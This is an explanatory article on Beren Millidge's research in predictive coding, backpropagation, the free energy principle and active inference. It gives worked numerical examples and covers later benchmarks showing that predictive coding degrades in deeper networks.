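# Beren Millidge's research before Zyphra: predictive coding, active inference and alignment work at Conjecture

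## The path from Edinburgh to Oxford and the basic ideas

Beren Millidge is a researcher in machine learning and computational neuroscience, and a co-founder of the AI company Zyphra, where he leads the technical teams. Before that he spent several years studying how brains learn. His best-known result, which he and colleagues at Sussex posted in 2020, links predictive coding, a theory of how the cortex works, to backpropagation, the algorithm that trains nearly all modern neural networks. A close enough link would have given neuroscience a possible answer to the old question of how a brain works out which of its connections to change after a mistake. Millidge later decided that the work had not provided one, and described the whole line of research, including his own papers, as largely a dead end, because the assumptions that make the two algorithms agree remove most of what made predictive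 coding attractive as a biological theory.

### Education and the PhD years

Millidge's curriculum vitae lists a first-class degree in psychology, philosophy and linguistics from Oxford (2013–16), an MSc in artificial intelligence from Edinburgh (2016–17) and a PhD there under Richard Shillcock (2017–21). By his own account, he started the MSc with almost no programming and little mathematics beyond school level. He came across predictive coding while writing his master's dissertation, on a neural-network model of autistic savantism. The dissertation won the university's prize for the best AI dissertation of the year.

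Most of what is known about how the research programme formed comes from Millidge's own self-critical account. He kept a diary during the PhD, turned it into a month-by-month history in 2021, and added second thoughts in 2023. He spent much of the first year on a start-up idea and side projects, including eye-tracking. In spring 2018 he worked through Bogacz (2017), *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, and coded small versions of its models. That November, more than a year into the PhD and with nothing publishable, he decided to work only on predictive coding and the free energy principle. He then spent about two weeks coming to understand Buckley, Kim and colleagues (2017), *The free energy principle for action and perception*, and two papers by Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who proposed the principle. The first paper he considered publishable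 came in June 2019, almost two years after he started.

That paper got him invited to give a talk at the University of Sussex, which led to a research visit from January 2020. There he worked with Christopher Buckley, Anil Seth and Alexander Tschantz, who was then also a PhD student. The dates of his papers fit his account of a late burst. His PhD thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (Millidge, 2021), lists fourteen papers as its basis. Nine date from 2020, and Tschantz and Buckley co-authored all nine.

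Millidge attributes the change to mentorship and to having people around who could tell him when a question was not worth pursuing. He is probably right, but his own studying seems to have helped too. According to his log, he spent two hours or more a day through 2019 watching lectures on the mathematics he lacked. Several of the 2020 papers draw on control theory and inference methods that he had studied with little result at the time. Shillcock had also let him work on topics well outside the planned project.

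He wrote most of the thesis in the first three months of 2021 and joined Rafal Bogacz's group at Oxford that April. The MRC Brain Network Dynamics Unit's *A warm welcome to Beren* described his overall goal as merging machine learning with neuroscience, and mentioned his interest in how the cortex could assign credit as deep networks do. He stayed until September 2022. From February of that year he also consulted for Verses on applied problems in vision, robotics and logistics.

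### Credit assignment and backpropagation

*Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) introduces credit assignment, which means working out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error at the output. Its example is a child who misreads a letter aloud. The fault may lie in connections in visual areas, in speech areas or somewhere between, and it usually lies in several places at once.

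The smallest network that shows the problem is a chain of three units. The input unit has activity 1. It connects to a hidden unit with weight 2, so the hidden unit has activity 2. The hidden unit connects to the output unit with weight 0.5, so the output is 1. The correct output is 3, so the output error is 2.

Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to work out each unit's share of the error, starting at the output and moving backwards. The hidden unit's error is the output error multiplied by the weight between the two units, or 2 × 0.5 = 1. Each connection then changes in proportion to the activity entering it times the error of the unit it leads to. That gives 2 × 2 = 4 for the connection into the output and 1 × 1 = 1 for the connection into the hidden unit. Scaling both numbers down by a small learning rate and adding them to the weights moves the output towards 3.

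The same principle applies in a real network, where a hidden unit adds up the errors of all the units it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight. A unit with a curved response also multiplies by the slope of the curve. As Millidge points out, the backward sweep takes about as much computation as running the network forwards, however many weights there are. This is a large part of why the method scales.

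Backpropagation faces two main objections as a model of the brain, and the chain shows both. To change the connection from input to hidden unit, backpropagation needs the hidden unit's error, which depends on what happened at the output, and a synapse has no obvious access to that. Bogacz states the usual requirement of local plasticity, which means that a synapse should change only in response to activity in the two neurons it joins. Backpropagation breaks this rule at every layer except the last, and even there something has to deliver the output error.

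The other objection is that the forward signal and the returning error both pass through the same weight of 0.5. Biological synapses carry signals in one direction, so a brain would need a separate return connection with a matching weight, and would have to keep the two matched as learning changed the forward one. Neuroscientists call this the weight transport problem. Whittington and Bogacz note that two-way connections are more common in cortex than chance would predict, but they are not always present, and their presence would not explain why the weights should match. In the same review, they raise the further difficulty that real neurons send spikes, while artificial ones send continuous values.

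The weight transport problem now seems somewhat less serious, because networks can learn with fixed, random return weights. The forward weights gradually align with them, although Millidge reports that this does not usually work in deep networks. Researchers are still looking for better solutions, and *Spike-based alignment learning solves the weight transport problem* proposes one that uses spikes.

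Non-local information is the harder problem. The brain could avoid it by broadcasting a single reward signal, perhaps dopamine, to every synapse. But a global signal does not distinguish the synapses that helped from those that were merely active at the time, so learning is slow and noisy in large networks. Backpropagation gives each connection its own correction, and any alternative has to match that precision.

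Whether the brain approximates backpropagation remains an open question. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *'Backpropagation and the brain' realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, built a simulated cortical circuit in which some cells carry activity and others carry errors, and its dynamics approximate backpropagation. They point to recordings from several species in which neurons respond to a mismatch between expected and actual stimuli. The simulation shows only that a brain could work this way.

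### Predictive coding

Predictive coding started as a theory of perception, with no connection to backpropagation. *Predictive Coding* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) traces the cortical version to David Mumford, who proposed in 1992 that higher areas send down a template of the predicted input and lower areas send up only the part that doesn't match. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a small network that worked this way. It reproduced the puzzling behaviour of some visual neurons, which fire when a bar ends just outside the patch of the visual field they respond to, but stay quiet when the bar continues. If signals only travelled upwards, these neurons could not be sensitive to anything outside their patch. In Rao and Ballard's network, a higher layer predicts that the bar will continue, and the neuron's firing is the prediction error when the bar ends.

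In the theory of the cortex, predictions run down towards the senses. For a task such as naming digits, researchers reverse the direction, so that each layer predicts the next one on the way from the input to the answer. Max and colleagues stress that this only swaps the two ends of the network and does not change the algorithm.

Learning then happens in two stages. During the first, the inference phase, the weights stay fixed and both ends of the network hold their given values, while the activities in between change until the prediction errors are as small as possible overall. A prediction error is a unit's activity minus the value predicted for it. The weights change in the second stage, and Millidge, Seth and Buckley recommend waiting until the activities have nearly settled before updating them. They also describe the usual biological interpretation, in which activities are firing rates,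 which change quickly, and weights are synaptic strengths, which change slowly. Settling corresponds to perception and weight change to learning.

In the three-unit chain, for example, the input is held at 1 and the output at the correct answer, 3. The prediction for the hidden unit is 2, and the prediction for the output is half the hidden unit's activity. If that activity stays at 2, the hidden unit's error is 0 and the output's error is 2. If it rises, the hidden unit's error grows while the output's shrinks. The sum of the squared errors is smallest at an activity of 2.8, where the errors are 0.8 and 1.6.

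The weights now change by the same rule as before, which multiplies the activity entering a connection by the error at its far end. The update is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 for the connection into the hidden unit and 2.8 × 1.6 = 4.48 for the connection into the output, compared with 1 and 4 under backpropagation.

The numbers are close but not equal, and most of the later argument concerns that difference. The hidden unit's error is exactly the output's error multiplied by the connecting weight of 0.5, as in backpropagation. Whittington and Bogacz show that this relation holds in general when the network is at rest. The sizes of the errors and the activities that multiply them differ from those in backpropagation because the hidden unit has moved away from its original value. The 2020 proof specifies conditions under which the difference disappears.

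This deals with the locality objection fairly well. Each weight change uses only quantities present at the two ends of the connection, and information about the error reaches the hidden unit as the network settles, with no separate backward sweep. The weight transport problem remains, because to settle at 2.8 the hidden unit has to receive the output's error multiplied by 0.5, which is the forward weight. The standard form also pairs each unit with exactly one error unit, a more regular arrangement than anatomists find in cortex. Millidge spent part of 2020 testing to what extent a network could do without these features.

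### Variational free energy

Minimising squared errors may look like an arbitrary choice. The justification comes from Bayesian statistics, through a quantity called variational free energy:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o,s)]

Here o is an observation and s is the hidden state of the world that caused it. In Bogacz's example, a simple animal observes the brightness of a piece of food and has to infer its size. The animal's model is p(o,s), the joint probability of a size and a brightness. It is the product of p(s), how common each size is, and p(o|s), how likely each brightness is for food of that size. The animal's current guess is q(s), a probability distribution over sizes. E_q means an average over s, weighted by q(s), and ln is the natural logarithm.

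Bayes' rule would give the ideal guess, p(s|o), directly. But it requires p(o), the overall probability of the observation, and that means summing over every state that could have produced it, which is usually out of reach. Free energy avoids the sum. Since p(o,s) equals p(s|o) times p(o), the formula above is the same as

F = KL[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. The observation fixes the last term, so changing q to lower F brings the guess closer to the ideal one. It also follows that F can never fall below −ln p(o). Buckley and colleagues call that floor surprisal, to keep it apart from the feeling of surprise: it is large when an observation is improbable under the model.

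Squared errors appear once the distributions are Gaussian, the familiar bell curve. Let the guess shrink to a single best value, μ. Averaging over q then just means putting μ in place of s, and F becomes −ln p(o,μ), give or take a constant. Let observations scatter around a predicted value g(μ) with variance σₒ², and let states scatter around a prior expectation m with variance σₛ². The logarithm of a bell curve is, up to a constant, minus the squared distance from its centre divided by twice its variance. So, for fixed variances,

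F = (o − g(μ))² / 2σₒ² + (μ − m)² / 2σₛ² + constant

Both numerators are squared prediction errors, one for the senses and one for prior belief. Dividing each by its variance gives less weight to an unreliable source.

In Bogacz's example, the brightness is 2, the predicted brightness is the square of the size, the expected size is 3 and both variances are 1. At the expected size, the predicted brightness is 9 and F, leaving out the constant, is 24.5. Gradient descent from there brings μ to about 1.6, where F is about 1.1. The brightness alone would give a size of about 1.4, so the prior belief raises the estimate slightly.

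With several layers, F has one squared error for each layer. Both stages of predictive coding reduce F, first by changing the activities and then by changing the weights. In the three-unit chain, F is lowest when the hidden activity is 2.8. The simplification keeps only a single best value for the size, so it leaves out the animal's uncertainty, even when the exact answer is a lopsided distribution.

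### Predictive coding, the free energy principle and active inference

Friston's free energy principle applies the same formula much more broadly. He holds that any system that persists as something distinct from its surroundings can be described as minimising variational free energy. Buckley and colleagues illustrate this with a fish. A fish that survives is nearly always in water, so it must mostly avoid observations that would be improbable for a fish. It cannot calculate surprisal, but it can keep variational free energy low, and surprisal never exceeds free energy. Later versions replace this intuition with a mathematical argument about systems that hold a steady state behind a statistical boundary. In his thesis, Millidge examines the argument's assumptions and warns that the validity of many is still unsettled.

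Friston and others built active inference on the free energy principle to explain action. An agent can lower free energy through perception, by improving its guess, or through action, by changing what it observes. For example, an agent whose model predicts a comfortable temperature but who senses cold can remove the error by moving somewhere warmer. Buckley and colleagues treat action in roughly this way, as a form of control. In the versions Millidge worked on, the agent looks further ahead and compares plans by their expected free energy, a score that rewards both reaching preferred outcomes and gaining information.

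Millidge writes that predictive coding and active inference do not strictly need the full mathematics of Friston's principle, and that as theories about the real world they "rise or fall on empirical considerations". Doubts about the principle therefore need not be doubts about predictive coding, though people often treat the three as a package. The derivation of predictive coding above used Bayes' rule, bell curves and a single best guess, with no assumption about what a system must do to go on existing. Rao and Ballard also published their network seven years before Friston and his colleagues set out the principle in 2006. Because predictive coding does not depend on the principle, a predictive coding network that learns to recognise digits is very little evidence that everything which persists minimises free energy.

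## What the mathematics shows

### When the two algorithms agree

In the three-unit chain, predictive coding and backpropagation gave similar but unequal weight changes because the hidden unit's activity shifted while the network settled. In *An Approximation of the Error Backpropagation Algorithm in a Predictive Coding Network*, Whittington and Bogacz (2017) worked out when this difference disappears in ordinary layered networks.

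If the network already gives the correct answer, the hidden activities do not move and neither method changes any weight. The activities move only a little if the answer is nearly right. Whittington and Bogacz also limited the movement for badly wrong answers by giving the output layer a much larger variance than the other layers, which weakened the effect of its error, and raising the learning rate to compensate. As the variance grows, the weight changes converge to those of backpropagation. However, the hidden errors become very small, and Whittington and Bogacz concede that learning from such small signals is less plausible in a brain.

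Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley extended the result beyond layered networks in *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (2020). A computation graph has no loops and breaks a calculation into nodes, each of which applies a differentiable function to the values of earlier nodes. A single proof applies to nearly every modern network because nearly all of them have such a graph.

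Each node i has an activity xᵢ, a prediction x̂ᵢ that depends on the nodes feeding it, and an error εᵢ = xᵢ − x̂ᵢ. The activities settle by gradient descent on half the sum of the squared errors. Changing an activity alters its own error and also the predictions it helps to make, so

dxᵢ/dt = −εᵢ + Σⱼ εⱼ · ∂x̂ⱼ/∂xᵢ

where j runs over the nodes that i feeds. The first term pulls the activity back towards its prediction. The second pushes it towards values that would reduce the errors further on. At equilibrium the two cancel, and

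εᵢ = Σⱼ εⱼ · ∂x̂ⱼ/∂xᵢ

The rest of the proof works backwards from the output, where the error is the target minus the prediction. For a squared-error loss, this is the negative gradient of the loss. If the error at every node that i feeds is also the negative gradient of the loss at that node, then by the chain rule the same is true of εᵢ. The same step applies to the nodes before i, and so on back to the input. Each weight changes by its node's error times the derivative of that node's prediction with respect to the weight, exactly as in backpropagation.

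### The fixed prediction assumption

A chain with input 1, weights 1 and 2, and target 3 shows what the argument leaves out. The forward pass gives a hidden activity of 1 and an output of 2, so the output error is 1. Backpropagation gives the hidden unit an error of 2 × 1 = 2 and changes the first weight by 2 and the second by 1.

In unmodified predictive coding, the hidden activity h settles at 1.4, the value that minimizes (h − 1)² + (3 − 2h)². The errors are 0.4 and 0.2, which satisfy the equilibrium equation because 0.4 = 2 × 0.2. But the weight changes are 0.4 and 1.4 × 0.2 = 0.28.

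If the predictions stay at their forward-pass values, 1 for the hidden unit and 2 for the output, the output error remains 1 however far the hidden unit moves. The hidden activity rises to 3, where its error is 2. The weight changes are then 2 and 1, provided the rule for the second weight uses the hidden unit's original activity of 1 rather than its settled value of 3.

| Method | Hidden activity | Hidden error | Output error | Change to first weight | Change to second weight |
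|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Predictive coding, fixed predictions | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Predictive coding, unmodified | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.28 |
| Predictive coding, output variance 100, errors and changes multiplied by 100 | 1.02 | 1.92 | 0.96 | 1.92 | 0.98 |

Holding the predictions in this way is called the fixed prediction assumption. The July 2020 version of the proof relies on it without naming it, while the 2022 journal version states it explicitly. *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning in Predictive Coding Networks* (Millidge, Song and colleagues, 2023) identifies the step that needs it. The equilibrium equation matches backpropagation only if its slopes, ∂x̂ⱼ/∂xᵢ, take their forward-pass values. In the chain, the slope is 2 wherever the hidden unit settles, so the assumption doesn't affect it. The assumption matters there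 because it stops the output error from shrinking to 0.2.

Rosenbaum (2021) explains in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* why waiting longer for the network to settle cannot replace the assumption. The chain rule makes the product of slopes a true gradient only if every activity equals its prediction, but then all the errors would be zero and there would be nothing to learn. He also checked this numerically in a five-layer network. With small steps and more than a hundred iterations, the updates came close to the true gradients in the last two layers but differed substantially in the first two.

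Rosenbaum argues that predictive coding with fixed predictions is algorithmically equivalent to a direct implementation of backpropagation, and he questions whether it should be called more biologically plausible. The chain supports his argument, because the hidden unit's gradual rise from 1 to 3 only produces the number 2, which backpropagation gets from a single multiplication. A brain would also have to preserve each unit's old activity and prediction while the unit took on new values, and the original theory has no mechanism for that.

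### The infinitesimal inference limit

Fixing the predictions turned out to be one of several routes to the same gradients. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models*, explain most of the others with one argument. They consider any network that settles by minimising an energy E, and split it into an internal energy I and the loss L at the output:

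E = I + λL

The number λ sets how strongly the target influences the network. With λ = 0, the network settles as if there were no target, and the slope of the internal energy I is zero at that resting point. When the target is switched on, the activities x follow −∂I/∂x − λ∂L/∂x. The first term is still zero at the start, so the activities first move exactly along the negative gradient of the loss L. As they move further, the first term opposes the movement, and their direction matches the negative gradient less closely. In the infinitesimal inference limit, the resting point with the target on is vanishingly close to the one without it.

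One algorithm, from Song and colleagues in 2020, uses the first movement. It gives exact gradients, but the error reaches one layer at a time, so the network needs control signals to time each layer's update. The alternatives let the whole network settle again and keep the second resting point close to the first. Contrastive Hebbian learning does this with weak feedback connections. It compares how units fire together when the target is present and when it is absent, and strengthens connections according to the difference. Equilibrium propagation keeps the feedback at full strength and uses a small λ to nudge the output only slightly towards the target. Predictive coding can use either method, and it needs only one settling phase because its errors are all zero without a target. In the chain, λ = 0.01 gives the same numbers as an output variance of 100.

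When the two resting points are close together, the error in the gradient grows roughly in proportion to the distance between them. The fixed-prediction result does not fit this pattern well. The hidden unit in the chain moves from 1 to 3, which is not a small distance, but the gradient is still exact because the predictions stay fixed as the unit moves.

In *Thoughts on future of PC* (2023), Millidge concluded that this research was largely a dead end, as was work on equilibrium propagation and contrastive Hebbian learning. He wrote that he and others had been "nerdsniped" into studying a relationship that takes a few lines of simple mathematics to show. His objection about biological plausibility seems right for the methods above, because they rely on stored copies of old values, precisely timed control signals, or differences so small that neural noise might obscure them. He still thought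 that brains learn by some form of approximate Bayesian inference and that prediction errors were a useful way to think about credit assignment.

The verdict seems slightly too general. In 2026, Francesco Innocenti and colleagues showed that the gradients of predictive coding converge to those of backpropagation in networks much wider than they are deep, even when the predictions are not held fixed. The chain suggests how width could help. Its output error falls from 1 to 0.2 because settling divides it by 1 + 2², where 2 is the output weight. With many hidden units, the sum of their squared output weights replaces 2². If the weights shrink fast enough as the network widens, that sum goes to zero and the output error keeps its full size.

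Their theory covers only linear networks, whose output changes in proportion to their input, so the evidence for realistic networks is experimental. The result also does not solve the weight transport problem. If a wide network spreads the correction over many units, each unit's share may be tiny, which again raises Whittington and Bogacz's concern about small errors.

### Which minima unmodified predictive coding reaches

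Millidge recommended that researchers stop pursuing the equivalence with backpropagation and study predictive coding where the two differ. In *A Theoretical Framework for Inference and Learning*, he and his colleagues prove a theorem that the unmodified algorithm, prospective configuration, should converge to a critical point (a point where the gradient is zero) of the same loss that backpropagation minimises.

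They split the free energy into the output loss and the errors in all the other layers. Starting from the forward pass, settling lowers the output loss and raises the other errors, until any further small reduction in one would raise the other by the same amount. The weight update then reduces the remaining errors. The proof requires small learning steps, a suitable starting point for the activities and a settling phase that reaches equilibrium. A critical point can be a saddle or a poor minimum, so the theorem does not establish the paper's broader claim that deep predictive coding networks can in theory generalise as well as networks trained with backpropagation.

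A further difficulty arises when the network cannot fit all its data. Suppose the chain with weights 1 and 2 is given two contradictory examples, in which input 1 should produce 3 and then 1. The best compromise is the current output of 2, where backpropagation's changes cancel. In predictive coding, the hidden activity settles at 1.4 for the first example and 0.6 for the second, so the changes to the second weight are 0.28 and −0.12. They add up to 0.16, which moves the weight away from a minimum of the loss. The theorem is more likely to hold when every error can reach zero. The paper's demonstration is consistent with this, since training on a single image drove the loss to zero, whereas training on 500 images stalled at a very low value. The authors suggest that the finite learning rate may be the cause of the stall.

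### Where expected free energy gets its curiosity

In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley showed that expected free energy, the formula that makes active inference agents explore, is different from variational free energy applied to the future. Researchers had often described the two as the same.

Let q(o,s) be the observations and hidden states an agent predicts under a plan, and let p̃(o,s) be a model biased towards the outcomes it prefers. Carrying variational free energy forward gives

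F_future = E[ln q(s|o) − ln p̃(o,s)]

where E is an average over q(o,s). Expected free energy is

G = E[ln q(s) − ln p̃(o,s)]

The only change is that q(s), the belief before the observation, replaces q(s|o), the belief after it. Subtracting one from the other gives

G = F_future − E[ln q(s|o) − ln q(s)]

The last term is the expected information gain, the average distance between the agent's beliefs before and after it makes an observation. This gain is never negative, so minimising G favours plans from which the agent expects to learn.

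Future free energy contains no reward for gaining information. If the preferences concern only observations and the agent infers states exactly, F_future reduces to the average of −ln p̃(o), which does not include information gain. If the model instead combines preferred observations for each state with the agent's own predictions about states, as in the paper's main decomposition, information gain is added to the quantity the agent minimizes, so the agent avoids learning. For example, an agent that does not know which of two equally likely boxes holds food gains ln 2, or about 0.69, nats of information by looking into one. In the first version, with no preference among observations, F_future is the same whether or not the agent looks, while G is lower by 0.69 if it does. Because G subtracts information gain, it can also fall below the expected surprisal, so it loses the guarantee that made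 free energy useful, which is that it is an upper bound on surprisal.

Millidge, Tschantz, Seth and Buckley offered a different foundation in *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021). They distinguish agents that maximise the probability of preferred outcomes from agents that try to make the whole distribution of outcomes match a desired one. The matching objective is

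KL[q(o) ‖ p̃(o)] = −E[ln p̃(o)] − H[q(o)]

where H is entropy, a measure of how varied the predicted observations are. That entropy equals the expected information gain plus whatever randomness remains once the state is known, so an agent that matches distributions gets a reward for information automatically. For example, suppose the desired distribution is warm 90% of the time and cold 10%. A maximiser chooses to be warm always. A matcher prefers to be cold a tenth of the time, which brings the divergence to zero.

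The goal of matching a distribution explains the information term better than free energy does, but it leaves open why an agent should have that goal. Matching observations alone also rewards pure noise, because the entropy includes randomness that the agent can't learn from.

Active inference researchers have since tried to repair the derivation. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024), Champion and colleagues looked for a single definition that yields all the usual versions. The definition that does so restricts which preferences an agent can have, and the one with a known justification yields only some of the versions. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2025), de Vries and colleagues recover expected free energy by minimising ordinary variational free energy on a model with added prior beliefs that favour informative plans. This answers the complaint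 that the two quantities are unrelated, but it also supports much of Millidge's point, since the curiosity comes from the added priors.

### The physics of the free energy principle

Friston's principle is the larger claim that systems which persist behave as if they were inferring the causes of their observations. Miguel Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley tested its assumptions in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021). They used systems of a few weakly connected variables with linear dynamics and random noise, which are about the simplest the principle could apply to. Some variables represent the inside of the system, others represent the outside, and sensory and active variables form the boundary between them.

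The principle requires this boundary to be a Markov blanket, meaning that once the state of the boundary is known, the inside and the outside carry no further information about each other. Earlier work had often inferred a blanket from the absence of direct connections between inside and outside. Aguilera and colleagues found that this inference is not valid in general. In a system out of equilibrium, circulating influences can leave the inside and outside correlated even when the boundary's present state is known. The blanket, together with the theory's restrictions on circulating flows, held only in a narrow range of parameters. The systems in that range lacked asymmetries between perception and action, which is unusual for living things.

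Their other objection would apply even if every system had a blanket. The argument for inference uses the average internal state for each boundary state, and it equates the change in that average with the average of the system's actual changes. These can differ even in linear systems, because two systems with the same boundary state but different histories can be changing in different directions.

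Conor Heins and Lancelot Da Costa replied in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022). They accepted that missing connections do not guarantee a blanket, and derived the exact conditions under which missing connections produce one when the steady state is Gaussian, including for some nonlinear systems. Friston and colleagues have developed a version of the principle based on whole paths through time. It answers the first objection more directly, because if inside and outside influence each other only through the boundary, the boundary's entire history can separate them where its present state does not. This version no longer includes the simpler claim about steady states that Aguilera and colleagues had tested.

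## Experiments with small networks and simulated agents

### The 2020 training runs

*Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* tested the 2020 proof, which applied to almost any network, on three common kinds. Millidge and his coauthors trained each network twice with the same architecture and settings, once with predictive coding and once with backpropagation. They used five random seeds for every comparison.

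Convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, learned to recognise digits in photographs (the SVHN dataset) and to sort small colour pictures into 10 or 100 categories (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The networks were small, with six filters in the first layer. A recurrent network with 256 hidden units predicted the national origin of a name from its letters. An LSTM, a recurrent network with a gated memory, predicted the next character in the works of Shakespeare.

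The two networks in each pair had almost indistinguishable accuracy curves on every task. But the convolutional networks trained with predictive coding needed about 100 settling steps for each weight update, and the LSTM needed 200. Each step takes about as much computation as a whole backward pass, so training with predictive coding took roughly 100 to 200 times as much computation as training with backpropagation.

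Equal accuracy was almost inevitable, because the method copies the gradients of backpropagation, and two networks that start alike and receive the same updates end up alike. The runs could still have failed if small gradient errors had built up over training, but this did not happen in the CIFAR-10 run that the authors tracked. In the LSTM, the error after 200 steps grew roughly in line with the length of the text sequence. These results are useful evidence that the method works numerically. They give no separate reason to think that predictive coding learns well, because any procedure that outputs the right gradients would have passed the same test.

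Some readers took the extra computation as evidence against the theory, arguing online that if a brain had to do a hundred times the work to copy backpropagation, it probably does something else. The paper had already attributed the figure to the use of serial computers. All the layers of a predictive coding network can update at once, and in a brain or an analogue circuit the settling could be a physical process that requires no calculation.

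That answer is only partly convincing. The layers can work in parallel, but the steps still have to happen in sequence, and spreading the work over many units does not reduce the number of operations. According to an appendix to the paper, fifty passes back and forth would take too long for an animal that has to react quickly, but the brain might need far fewer because the world changes slowly, so activities would already be near their settled values when new input arrives. The experiments did not test this because they used separate examples in random order.

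### Prospective configuration

In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) dropped the fixed prediction assumption and argued that departing from backpropagation in this way is an advantage. They called the result prospective configuration because the activities first move to the pattern that learning should produce.

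In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. The bear should now expect the sound less and the smell as much as before, but both expectations depend on the same hidden unit.

In the simulation, one input unit feeds one hidden unit, which feeds separate outputs for the sound and the smell. The input and all the weights are 1, so both outputs start at 1. The targets are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell, and the learning rate is 0.2. Backpropagation weakens both connections on the path to the sound. The sound output falls to 0.64, but the hidden unit now responds less to the river, so the smell output falls to 0.8. Correcting one association has damaged the other, an effect called interference.

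In predictive coding, the hidden unit h first settles at 2/3, the value that minimises (h − 1)² + (0 − h)² + (1 − h)². The smell unit then receives too little input and has an error of +1/3, so the update strengthens the connection to the smell and weakens the other two. Afterwards the sound output is 0.85 and the smell output is 0.97. The step is smaller than backpropagation's, but it also preserves the smell better relative to the change in sound. The smell output falls by 0.17 for every 1 that the sound output falls, compared with 0.56 under backpropagation.

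Song and colleagues measured this direction in larger random networks, with 64 units per layer and up to 25 layers. Interference grew with depth under backpropagation and stayed much lower under predictive coding.

Most of their learning tests used FashionMNIST, a set of 60,000 training pictures of clothing in ten categories, and a small network with 32 units in each hidden layer. They ran ten seeds and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. Predictive coding did better in four situations that animals also face:

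- **Online learning.** The network updated its weights after every picture instead of averaging over a batch. Predictive coding reached a lower test error, and its speed depended much less on batch size.
- **Little data.** It also reached a lower error when the training set contained only a few pictures per category.
- **Continual learning.** The network alternated between two tasks with five categories each, switching every four updates for 84 updates. Predictive coding forgot less of the task it had left and relearned it better.
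- **Changing environments.** Every 64 passes through the data, the experimenters shuffled the meanings of five of the ten outputs. The difference in average error was particularly large here.

It also earned more reward than backpropagation on three classic control problems, though with only three seeds.

These advantages were found in networks kept small on purpose, because large ones exceed 95% accuracy on FashionMNIST with either rule and leave no difference to measure. "Faster" means fewer weight updates, each of which usually took about 60 settling steps. Counting updates is reasonable for an animal that meets each event once, because its experience is scarce, but not for someone paying for computing time.

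The test on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret. To save time, the authors updated the weights at each of 16 settling steps instead of waiting for the activities to settle. To match this, they gave backpropagation 16 updates on every batch, which is unusual and may have put backpropagation at a disadvantage.

### Comparisons with people and animals

The same paper compared both learning rules with data from earlier experiments. In one, 24 people moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course. During training, a blue background went with a push in one direction (plus) and a red background with a push in the other (minus). When the experimenters later paired red with plus, people changed how they compensated on blue trials, and the change was larger than after a trial that paired blue with minus. If people had tied the push only to the background colour, a red trial should have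 taught them nothing about blue.

The simulated network has an input for each colour, a hidden unit for each context and an output for each direction. On the red-plus trial the blue input is 0, so under backpropagation the blue context unit is also 0 and the weights leaving it cannot change at any learning rate. In predictive coding, the plus outcome activates the blue context unit through the connection formed during training, and the unit's weights then change.

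In a second experiment, researchers scanned 16 people as they chose between two options. One was rewarded more often, and the better option occasionally switched. When people lost and then changed options, a signal of expected reward in the medial prefrontal cortex rose, as if losing on one option had raised their estimate of the other. A network with a single hidden unit reproduced this pattern when trained with predictive coding but not when trained with backpropagation. Song and colleagues report a similar contrast for fear conditioning in rats, where feedback can change what an animal learns about a stimulus that was absent from the trial.

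The close fits are weak evidence by themselves, because in each human experiment the authors adjusted four quantities to match four averages. It is more informative that backpropagation, with the same freedom to fit the data, could not produce the effect at all in the stick task. The data still do not single out predictive coding. Other researchers had already explained the human results with Bayesian models in which people infer the hidden context and then learn. Prospective configuration shows how a small circuit could do this, but any circuit that infers the context before changing its weights might show the same pattern.

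### Deeper networks and the GPU forecast

Predictive coding's results in larger networks are worse. In *Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Pinchetti, Qi and colleagues tested standard predictive coding and several variants against backpropagation. The table gives the accuracy of each method on CIFAR-10. The VGG networks are convolutional, with five, seven and nine layers, and ResNet-18 has 18 layers with shortcut connections. Where the researchers tried two loss functions, the table shows the better result.

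| Network | Standard predictive coding | Best variant | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-5 | 88.0% | 89.5% | 89.4% |
| VGG-7 | 84.6% | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| VGG-9 | 78.1% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 53.7% | 70.4% | 93.2% |

Backpropagation becomes more accurate as networks get deeper, while predictive coding becomes less accurate. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, the best variant of predictive coding reached 16% accuracy with ResNet-18, compared with 58% for backpropagation. Standard predictive coding also shows no advantage on CIFAR-10 in the shallowest network, although Song and colleagues had found an advantage there with a different convolutional network.

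In all three VGG networks, the best variant nudged the output slightly towards the target in one pass through the data and slightly away from it in the next. Small nudges bring predictive coding closer to backpropagation, so the variant that worked best at moderate depth was probably the least like prospective configuration.

One clue to the cause is that, in the benchmark, a three-layer network that settled in steps of size 0.01 had a squared error about a million times smaller in its first hidden layer than in its last. Steps of size 1 removed the imbalance but gave much worse accuracy.

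*What most people call Predictive Coding isn't actually Predictive Coding*, a 2026 essay by Goemaere, explains how the error signal fades from layer to layer. A simulation has to advance in small steps, because large ones can make neighbouring units amplify each other's signals until they explode. But a small step passes on only a fraction of the error. With weights of 1 and a step size of 0.1, an output error of 1 first reaches the next layer back as 0.1, the layer before that as 0.01, and the tenth layer back as one ten-billionth. Further steps build the signal up slowly. A 20-layer linear network took more than 10,000 steps to settle, but researchers commonly stop after 20 to 40.

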